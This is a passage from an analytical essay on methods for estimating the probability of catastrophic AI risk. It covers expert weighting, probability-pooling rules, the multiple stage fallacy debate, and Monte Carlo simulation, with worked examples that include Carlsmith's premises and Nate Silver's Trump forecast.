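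This is good evidence that an expert's stated confidence needs checking. The evidence that Cooke's weights improve forecasts is more mixed. Cooke and a colleague compared them with equal weights across 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with the comparison. They scored each method by calibration times information, the quantity that Cooke's method rewards, and they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, which gave his method an advantage.

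Calleo tested the weights on new questions, using simulated experts. Performance weights without a cut-off gave 13–19% less forecasting error than equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which put almost all the weight on one or two experts, this advantage mostly disappeared. The simulated experts kept the same biases from the seed questions to the new ones, which favours performance weighting. Real experts may be less consistent when the subject changes.

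Seed questions can also mislead when their answers share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unforeseen worldwide surge could have made a good expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that in three studies of this type, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

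An analyst of catastrophic AI risk faces a more basic difficulty, since there are no past cases of the catastrophe from which to draw seed questions. Short-term questions, such as next year's score on an AI test, could identify people who are badly overconfident. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions helped identify the most valuable forecasters in the tournament, but a forecast for 2070 is not very similar to one for next year. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that equal weights at least avoid a further source of error, the uncertainty in the weights themselves. Equal weights are the safer default unless the analyst has seed questions close to the subject.

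Another option is to correct the experts' answers. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes a model that makes an overconfident expert's forecasts less extreme and allows for correlation between experts, so that two experts who rely on the same sources count for less than two independent ones. Estimating those corrections also requires a track record, so the shortage of suitable questions limits this method too.

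### Why the order of pooling matters

Even with equal weights, the analyst has to decide whether to pool the experts' probabilities at each step or only at the end. Suppose a disaster needs three steps. Expert A gives each step a conditional probability of 0.9, for a product of 0.729, and expert B gives each step 0.1, for a product of 0.001. Four reasonable-looking rules for combining these estimates give four different probabilities of disaster.

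| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the experts' products | (0.729 + 0.001) / 2 | 36.5% |
| Product of the mean steps | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of the final odds | √(2.69 × 0.001001) = 0.0519, converted back to a probability | 4.9% |
| Geometric mean of the products | √(0.729 × 0.001) | 2.7% |

The mean of the products suits an analyst who thinks that one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. The risk then has a 50% chance of being 72.9% and a 50% chance of being 0.1%, which averages 36.5%. Its weakness is that the higher estimate dominates the average. If B lowered the final figure from one in a thousand to one in a million, the pooled result would barely change.

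Averaging each step first assumes that an expert's answer at one step is unrelated to the same expert's answer at the next. That can be fair when different specialists answer for different steps, say virologists for one and economists for another, but it fails for A and B because A gives the higher probability at every step. If the first step happens, it is evidence for A, who thought it nine times as likely as B did. A's share of the weight should then rise from 50% to 90%, and the pooled probability of the second step from 50% to 82%. After the second step, the same reasoning gives 89% for the third. The product 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is 36.5% again, whereas averaging each step first gives 12.5% because it leaves out these changes in weight.

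With the geometric mean of the odds, if new evidence leads both experts to double their odds, the pooled odds also double, so the analyst gets the same result by updating before or after pooling. The simple mean lacks this property. It also barely changes when one expert's answer drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, whereas the geometric mean falls sharply. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The result again depends on the stage at which the analyst pools. At each step A's odds are 9 and B's are 1/9, so their geometric mean is 1, or 50%, and the product of the three steps is 12.5%.

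The geometric mean of the probabilities gives 2.7% whether the analyst pools at each step (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) or at the end, so it is convenient for order-of-magnitude estimates. Its flaw is that the pooled probabilities of disaster and survival don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the two experts' survival probabilities is 52.0%, which brings the total to only 54.7%. Scaling both figures up to total 100% gives a 4.9% chance of disaster, the same as the geometric mean of the odds.

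When experts hold different views of the whole problem, pooling at the end is better than pooling step by step, because it keeps each person's answers together. Murray and colleagues do this with a simulation in which each run picks one of the nine experts at random and takes every value in the model from that person. With A and B, half the runs would use only A's numbers and half only B's, for an average of 36.5%. If the simulation picked a new expert at random for each step, three quarters of the runs would mix A's and B's numbers into a combination that neither expert believes, and the average would drop to 12.5%.

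### Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters

Carlsmith published his probability estimates partly so that people could disagree with him productively, and they did. Twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2070, and most also gave one for each premise. The superforecasters, working through Good Judgment, gave their final answers to the same questions in May 2023.

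| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems become possible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
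| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

(The rows for premises 2 to 6 leave out Soares, who used a three-step version. The row for premise 6 also leaves out one reviewer who may have misread it.)

The combined estimate from the twelve reviewers depends on the pooling rule. The mean of their overall figures is about 17%, the median about 2.8%, and the geometric mean of their odds about 1.3%, so "the reviewers' average" could be almost any figure from 1% to 17% unless the rule is named. The lowest figure, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad. Leaving it out raises the geometric result from 1.3% to 3.4%, but the mean only from 17% to 18%.

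The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their medians multiply to about twice his figure for the first three and about a fiftieth of his figure for the last three. Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat towards their view, but not far. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-term questions. He also regards premise 6 as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority.

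The forecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. Such a gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose an argument has two steps, and one forecaster gives them 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and a third gives 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Forecasters whose direct estimates differ from their own products would also produce a gap. An analyst has to look at each person's answers to tell which has happened, which is a good reason to publish them in full.

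### How the choice of panel shifts every branch

If experts' errors were unrelated from one branch to the next, overestimates at some steps would partly offset underestimates at others. But if the experts are generally pessimistic, their errors will tend to run in the same direction at every step and won't offset each other.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists, debated 59 questions, provides evidence that pessimism carries over from one risk to another. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports the median estimates after discussion. Specialists put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. For a non-engineered pathogen, the figures were 8.14% and 3.62%. Knowledge of biotechnology might explain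 the first gap, but it doesn't obviously explain why the specialists' estimate was also more than twice as high for a non-engineered pathogen.

General pessimism would explain both gaps, but the evidence for it is limited. The two risks are partly related, since vaccines and hospitals help against either kind of outbreak. The medians also compare groups, so they do not show that the same people gave high estimates on both questions. The quality of the debate is also disputed. Clancy says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said there was barely any arguing in their subgroup.

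Carlsmith's reviewers allow a rough check on individuals, though only within a single risk. Among the ten who gave figures for both premises 3 and 5, the rank correlation between the two is 0.83, so people who thought safe systems would be hard to build also tended to think that failures would escape control. The correlation is weaker between premises 1 and 5, at 0.41, and close to zero between premises 3 and 4, at 0.10. With only ten people these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that reviewers lean the same way on some branches and not on others. The superforecasters also fit this pattern, since they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith on half the premises and lower ones on the rest.

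When a panel leans high or low on every premise, multiplication magnifies the lean. If one panel's odds are double Carlsmith's at every premise, his 40% becomes 57%, his 65% becomes 79%, and the product rises from 5.1% to 17.6%. If another panel's odds are half of his throughout, the product is 0.9%. The two results differ by a factor of about twenty, although neither panel would look extreme on any single question.

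Adding more people from the same circle does not remove a bias they share, and specialists in a danger may well have chosen the field because they already thought the danger was large. Clancy kept the two groups' forecasts separate, and his estimates of the yearly extinction risk from new biotechnology differed by a factor of 140 depending on which group he used. Merging the groups would have hidden this difference. An analyst building a tree can also keep groups separate, and can ask every expert about one or two risks unrelated to the tree. If a panel gives unusually high answers to those questions too, its high answers on the branches probably have the same cause.

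## Whether multiplied estimates come out too low

A panel that leans one way can push every branch probability in the same direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that multiplying stages tends to do this whoever answers the questions, and always downwards. About ten years ago he named the error the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, quotes his account of it in a 2026 essay, and it contains three separate claims:

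- When people imagine that the earlier steps have happened, they don't revise their beliefs enough before judging the next step, so their conditional probabilities are too low.
- People prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.
- People list steps that the outcome does not need, because there are other ways to reach the same stage.

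The chain rule still holds, so if a product is too low, either some of the inputs are too low or the tree leaves out a route. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the approach gives systematically low answers, but nobody seems to have tallied past multiplied forecasts to see how often this happens. The debate relies on a few well-known cases and on experiments about related kinds of judgement.

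### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the editor of the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president, from holding the public's attention to overcoming an attempt by party leaders to stop him. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, according to his explanation reproduced in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

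Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* acknowledges that a single result cannot prove that 2% was wrong. But the result counts in favour of people who gave higher figures, since a forecaster who said 12% gave the actual outcome six times the probability that Silver did. In May 2016, Silver concluded that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). Over six stages, 10% requires an average of 68% per stage and 15% requires 73%. By his own later standard, Silver was about 20 percentage points too low at each stage, which made the product six to ten times too low.

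Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, blame dependence between the stages. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage helps at the others, and winning also brings momentum. Their claim that Silver assumed independent stages is not quite fair, because a chance of surviving each *subsequent* stage is already conditional on reaching it. A figure of 50% throughout could be right if the later stages were much harder, but the growing difficulty would have to cancel the growing evidence of Trump's strength at every stage, which would be a remarkable coincidence. By the last stage, Trump would have won early states and collected delegates, and party leaders would have had much less than an even chance of stopping him.

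Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's later estimates of Trump's chances: 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12–13% in early January. In a tree with six 50% stages, the probability doubles with each stage survived, to 3.1%, then 6.3%, then 12.5%. Silver therefore reached the figure for three stages before any state had voted, when Trump had survived two at most. With four stages left, 12.5% implies about 59% for each. Silver did raise his conditional probabilities, but only after watching Trump survive. Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster should make the same revision at the start, by imagining that the earlier stages have been survived.

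Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also doubt that losing any one stage would have ended Trump's campaign. He did lose the first vote, in Iowa. If failing a stage halved a candidate's chances instead of ending them, each 50% stage would multiply the total by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and six stages would give 18%. That is more than ten times the original estimate, with all the 50% figures unchanged.

However, the multiplication may not have been the main cause of the low number. Morris (2016) recalled in *Fortune* that Silver and his team had also compared Trump with earlier candidates whose campaigns failed, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. Someone who already expects a candidate to lose may choose stage probabilities that fit that expectation.

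### Avoiding probabilities near 1

Reluctance to give high probabilities makes the estimate for a long chain much too low. Ten steps judged at 80% each give 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 11%. If each step really has a 95% probability, the correct answer is 60%. Being 15 points too low at each step, which may look small on any one question, makes the final estimate less than a fifth of the correct figure.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can also make the product too high. Suppose the true probability is 95% for nine of the ten steps and 1% for the last. The true product is 0.63%. A cautious expert who gives 80% to the nine likely steps and 10% to the unlikely one gets 1.3%, about twice the true figure, because the error on the unlikely step outweighs the errors on the other nine. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore strongest for trees in which most steps are likely, and it can fail for a tree with one nearly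 impossible step.

Listing many alternative routes to a disaster can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If ten independent routes each have a 1% probability, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%. An expert who feels uncomfortable with a number as low as 1% and says 5% for each route gets about 40%.

Splitting survival into steps has the same effect, as an example from Harms shows. Someone who knows little about the year 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of humanity surviving superintelligent AI that year, and say the same for each of the other years in the next hundred. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. A person who believed the total risk was 5% would need to say 99.95% for each year, and few people have much feeling for the difference between 99% and 99.95%.

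### Experiments on splitting and combining

Critics of multiplication need to show that a person's overall judgement would have been better. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) gives a reason to doubt that it would. She offered people pairs of bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags. In one pair, the first bet won if a single draw from a bag with 50% red marbles was red. The second won if seven draws in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles were all red, with each marble put back after it was drawn. A clear majority preferred the seven draws, although they had a 48% chance of winning (0.9<sup>7</sup>) and the single draw had a 50% chance. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles, which had a 52% chance of winning.

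Participants seem to have started from the probability of one draw and adjusted too little for the number of draws, so they overestimated an outcome that needed every draw to succeed and underestimated one that needed only one success. This supports the main reply to Yudkowsky, that someone who refuses to split a claim into steps can fail to notice how much the claim requires. But Bar-Hillel's participants knew that the probability of each draw was 90%, whereas a forecaster has to guess the probability of each step, and multiplying the guesses does not correct errors in them.

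Some experiments also support the claim that people update too little. In a problem that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue, putting each one back before drawing the next. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%, but most people say 70–80%. An expert who makes the same error in a scenario tree will treat a run of successful steps as weaker evidence than it is. In other experiments, though, people err in the opposite direction, giving too much weight to a vivid piece of evidence and too little to how common the event is.

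*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, examined what happens when people split an event into alternatives. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause.

| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of three separate judgements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% (heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33%) | 92% |
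| Unnatural | 32% | 53% (accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11%) | 8% |

Splitting each category, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raised its total. People likewise gave a branch of the car fault tree more weight when it appeared as two. Splitting moved the total for natural deaths closer to the truth and the total for unnatural deaths further from it. The separate judgements also add up to 126%, which is impossible for categories that do not overlap.

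In *Judgmental decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared the accuracy of people who estimated a quantity directly with that of people who estimated its parts and multiplied them. In a reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting the quantity improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates worse.

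This result may not favour scenario trees, even though the probability of a catastrophe is uncertain and often extreme. Splitting an estimate into parts helps when the errors in the parts partly cancel. If ten factors are each wrong by a factor of 1.5 in unrelated directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6. A direct guess at an unfamiliar quantity can easily be further off. But if all ten errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of about 58. Errors in branch probabilities are more likely to go the same way than errors in ordinary quantities, because a probability cannot exceed 1. An expert judging a step whose true probability is 95% can be far too low but only slightly too high.

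The experiments give different answers because they test different tasks. Bar-Hillel's participants combined known probabilities, Tversky and Koehler's divided a category into alternatives, and MacGregor and Armstrong's multiplied quantities. None of the participants judged a long series of conditional probabilities for an event that had never happened, which is what a catastrophe tree requires.

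### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already working at large scale by the deadline.

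| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
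| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They write that any framework with ten probabilities to multiply is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny having omitted parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities. Some of their figures do reflect careful conditioning. They expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster in a world on its way to transformative AI, but they also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war in that world, since governments would feel threatened. Assuming that earlier steps succeed can therefore lower a later probability as well as raise it, a possibility Yudkowsky leaves out of his first claim.

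The order of the steps can also make the estimate too low. If production of chips and power has already grown massively by 2043, a war that derailed progress probably did not happen, so the probability of avoiding one should be close to 100% at that point in the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest in a footnote that some steps may make more sense in a different order. Their 70% for avoiding war is reasonable if the 46% for production assumes peace, but if the 46% already allows for war, they have counted the same danger twice. However, removing all five "derailment" steps raises the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so the total is low mainly because of the technical steps, especially the 16% for cost.

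Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their estimate in June 2023. Its deadline is seventeen years away, so it can't yet be judged right or wrong, but some of the steps look different now. They gave fast learning only a 40% probability, partly because many human skills take years of practice with feedback after each attempt. Harms, writing in 2026, lists reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers among the main uses of computing power in training. Developers can run such practice in many copies at once. This is evidence for fast learning in mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence for fast learning in work where feedback takes months.

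If a reader now treated both software steps as certain and changed nothing else, the product would rise to 1.7%. But early success on the software should raise the later conditional probabilities too. "By 2043" covers an invention in 2026 as well as one in 2042, and the earlier one would leave many more years to cut costs, build factories and improve robots.

### Five stages in a 2026 dispute

Harms wrote his essay in reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligent AI. The Bulldog named five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had failed. He put a 10% chance on nobody ever building superintelligent agents, 70% on ordinary training making them safe, 70% on better methods doing so, 60% on people shutting AI down after a near miss,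 and 20% on AI being unable to defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 2.6\%.$$

(This covers only AI that pursues the wrong aims. The Bulldog put the risk from people misusing AI at about 8%.)

The Bulldog denied committing the multiple stage fallacy, because he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He also argued that people often make the reverse mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who survived the first three stages would very likely survive the rest, whereas AI with the wrong aims might still fail to kill everyone.

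Harms replies that a person can say "given that the earlier stages failed" without taking the failure into account. One of the Bulldog's reasons for expecting better methods to work is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. But by that stage ordinary training, which includes reinforcement learning from human ratings, has already failed. Harms later accepted in a correction that the Bulldog may have meant ordinary safety methods in general, not just human ratings. That reading weakens some of Harms's other criticisms but strengthens the charge of double counting, because even fewer methods would remain for the next stage.

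Harms is persuasive here, but correcting the double count still leaves the two sides far apart. If the Bulldog lowered his 70% for better methods to 40%, his total would double to 5.2%. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and the Bulldog would have to change his mind about almost every stage to approach that estimate.

Harms also divides the Bulldog's shutdown stage into five requirements: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quotes the Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each give only about one in three, and calls the 60% for this stage "insanely overconfident". Harms criticises this kind of argument elsewhere in the essay. The five requirements are closely related, since an AI frightening enough to unite governments would also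 make them more willing to keep a ban. Splitting the stage into five therefore does not show that 60% is too high, though Harms may be right that it is.

### Direct judgement by 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a Delphi study instead of multiplying estimates. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and, as in the IDEA protocol, can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. For each of 24 types of AI risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

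Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. Even assuming practical safeguards were in place, it stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

These figures look much higher than Carlsmith's 5.1% or the Bulldog's 2.6%, but a loss of $100 billion is a far less severe top event than the lasting damage to humanity's whole future that Carlsmith's sixth premise requires. The comparison therefore cannot show that multiplying lowered the other estimates. Saeri and colleagues also describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

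Asking about 24 risks separately may also raise the answers, as unpacking did in Tversky and Koehler's experiment. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. But the risks overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the experts' answers imply only that the chance is at least 21.5%, not that it is 85%. Asking the experts directly whether *any* AI catastrophe will happen by late 2030 would show how much dividing the question into 24 parts affected their answers.

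### Checks on a published tree

A reader can test most of Yudkowsky's claims on a particular tree with a calculator.

- Find the average step by taking the *n*th root of the product of *n* steps. Carlsmith's six premises average 61%. An average of 68% would give 10%, roughly his revised view, so modest caution at each step could account for the whole difference.
- Merge neighbouring steps, as in the three-step version of Carlsmith's tree, and see whether the combined figure is still believable. The Bulldog's two 70% chances of making AI safe combine to 91%. If he would have said 75% when asked one question about both, his estimate should be 7.2% instead of 2.6%.
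- Write down the arguments for each probability and cross out any that an earlier step has already ruled out. This is how Harms found the double counting of reinforcement learning.
- Look for steps that the outcome does not strictly need. In Silver's tree, a candidate could lose an early state and still win the nomination.
- Work out what the estimate implies about the alternatives. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that if all 17 original candidates had faced Silver's six stages at 50% each, their chances would have added up to only about 27%, although somebody had to win. Silver could have answered that Trump's rivals faced easier stages. But then the other 16 would have had an average chance of about 6% each, and Trump, who was leading in the polls, would have been about a quarter as likely to win as a typical rival.

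## Carrying uncertainty through the tree with Monte Carlo simulation

Carlsmith's 5.1% is the product of six single numbers, none of them known exactly. An analyst who has a distribution for each branch, such as a Beta curve fitted to an expert's answers, can carry that uncertainty through to the result. The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every uncertain input at random many times and recomputes the result each time. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about what the resulting distribution means. One essay used such a distribution to argue that the risk from AI was less than a tenth of what its own survey suggested.

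### The procedure

For a chain of steps that must all happen, the procedure is:

1. Choose a distribution for each branch probability.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values and record the product.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Summarise the recorded products by their mean, their median and the range that holds the middle 90%.

One run on Carlsmith's tree might draw 71%, 85%, 22%, 58%, 47% and 99%, which multiply to 3.6%. The next run draws six new values and gets a different product.

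The simplest version draws each branch probability independently. This assumes that an error in one estimate is unrelated to errors in the others, which is often false. It does not require the steps themselves to be independent.

### The mean, the median and the upper tail

With independent draws, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Suppose one branch probability X takes the values x<sub>i</sub> with probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, and another, Y, takes the values y<sub>j</sub> with probabilities q<sub>j</sub>. Independence means that the pair (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>) comes up with probability p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub>, so

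$$E[XY] = \sum_i \sum_j x_i y_j\, p_i q_j = \Big(\sum_i x_i p_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j y_j q_j\Big) = E[X]\,E[Y].$$

For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums. A third branch is independent of the product XY, so the same argument extends to three steps and, by repeating it, to any number. The formula contains only the means, so widening the distributions without changing their means does not change the mean of the product.

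The median usually does change. If two steps each have an equal chance of being 20% or 80% likely, the four possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their mean is 25%, the same as if both steps were known to be 50% likely, but their median is 16%. The median is lower because one low value is enough to make the product low.

We can give each premise in Carlsmith's tree a Beta distribution with his credence as its mean. If the parameters *a* and *b* sum to 10, his 40% for premise 3 becomes Beta(4, 6), which puts 90% of its weight between 17% and 66%. The table shows the results for three widths, with approximate medians and ranges.

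| Sum of *a* and *b* | Standard deviation of a 40% step | Mean of the product | Standard deviation | Median | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 points | 5.1% | 1.7 points | 4.9% | 2.7% to 8.3% |
| 10 | 15 points | 5.1% | 3.5 points | 4.3% | 1.1% to 11.9% |
| 4 | 22 points | 5.1% | 5.6 points | 3.2% | 0.3% to 16.5% |

In the middle row, about 60% of the products fall below the mean and about 9% exceed 10%. With 10,000 runs, the random error in the simulated mean is about 3.5/√10,000 = 0.035 percentage points. More runs would shrink that error but would not narrow the 90% range, which comes from the widths the analyst chose.

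### A survey that put the risk at 1.6%

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if people invent AGI, and said a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. A health economist writing as Froolow entered with *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which argued that the chance was 1.6%.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, with some changes to fit the contest. They assumed that AGI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and excluded misuse by adding a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. The average answers to the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, not far from respondents' average direct estimate of the whole risk, 23.2%.

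Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random separately for each step, so a single forecast could combine the views of six people. In more than half of the forecasts the risk was below 3%, and in around 5% it was 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. The headline 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, converted back to a probability.

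Froolow's further calculations from the same answers suggest that the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% has a different cause from the one the essay gives, which is taking uncertainty into account.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by the geometric mean of the odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step by the ordinary mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated forecasts | 9.65% |
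| Geometric mean of the odds of the simulated forecasts | 1.6% |
| Ordinary mean of each respondent's own product | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of each respondent's own product | 2.3% |

The second and third rows almost agree, as the proof implies they should (missing answers and random sampling explain the small gap). Simulating the uncertainty therefore did not change the mean. The fall from 9.65% to 1.6% came from summarising the simulated forecasts with a geometric mean, which a few very low values can greatly reduce. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each step, the headline figure rose to about 7%.

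Mixing respondents' answers also lowers the estimate. The mean is 17.3% when each person's six answers stay together, and it falls to 9.65% when the simulation picks a new person at every step. The same effect lowered the average for experts A and B from 36.5% to 12.5% when the analyst pooled their answers step by step.

### Why the argument works for aliens

Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, which seems enough for many civilisations, yet we have detected none. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors, some of them uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Multiplying a best guess for each factor can give a large number, which makes the lack of detections puzzling.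 Sandberg and his colleagues used probability distributions for the factors instead, and found that the chance that no other civilisation exists was much higher than the best guesses suggested.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the point with a coin toss that creates 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising, because the chance of tails is 50%.

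*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's tree, explains why the argument does not carry over to a catastrophe. The Fermi question asks how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one. That depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end, and wider inputs really do put more of it there. Carlsmith's question asks how likely one event is, and the answer to that is the mean:

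$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_w P(\text{world } w) \cdot P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{world } w).$$

Suppose a coin toss chooses between two bags of 1,000 marbles, one with 100 red marbles and the other with one. The chance of drawing red is then either 10% or 0.1%. Over many repetitions of the toss and draw, red comes up 5.05% of the time, which is the mean of the two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%, and anyone who sold bets on red at that price would pay out about five times what they took in.

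Under the essay's own distribution, the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. In the discussion of the essay, Froolow said he was not sure there was a principled reason to prefer either average here, and that his main point was about the distribution.

### The Analytica model

The interactive version runs in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or load the figures that Carlsmith's reviewers gave. They can also give weight to broader arguments that don't rely on the six steps, such as comparisons with earlier technologies. To represent the reviewers' disagreement, the model fits a curve to the spread of their log odds at each step and runs a Monte Carlo simulation.

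When the simulation uses the spread of the reviewers' answers, half of the results fall below 1% and a tenth exceed 15%. *A Model-based Approach* interprets these figures as the views an expert would be likely to hold. This interpretation is doubtful because the model, like Froolow's simulation, draws the six answers independently and so mixes different reviewers' opinions. The median of the twelve reviewers' actual overall estimates was about 2.8%.

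Users can also start from Carlsmith's own credences and widen all six distributions together. The median result then falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The mean drops slightly because the model holds each input's median fixed instead of its mean.

Extra uncertainty about the steps can lower or raise the median risk, depending on whether catastrophe or survival needs all of them. It lowered the median in the example with two steps at 20% or 80%, where catastrophe needed both. If survival needs both instead, the median chance of survival is 16%, so the median risk is 84%, while the mean risk is 75%. The extra uncertainty has then raised the median risk, so the lower median in the first case doesn't show that knowing less about AI makes the world safer. The mean is unaffected in both cases.

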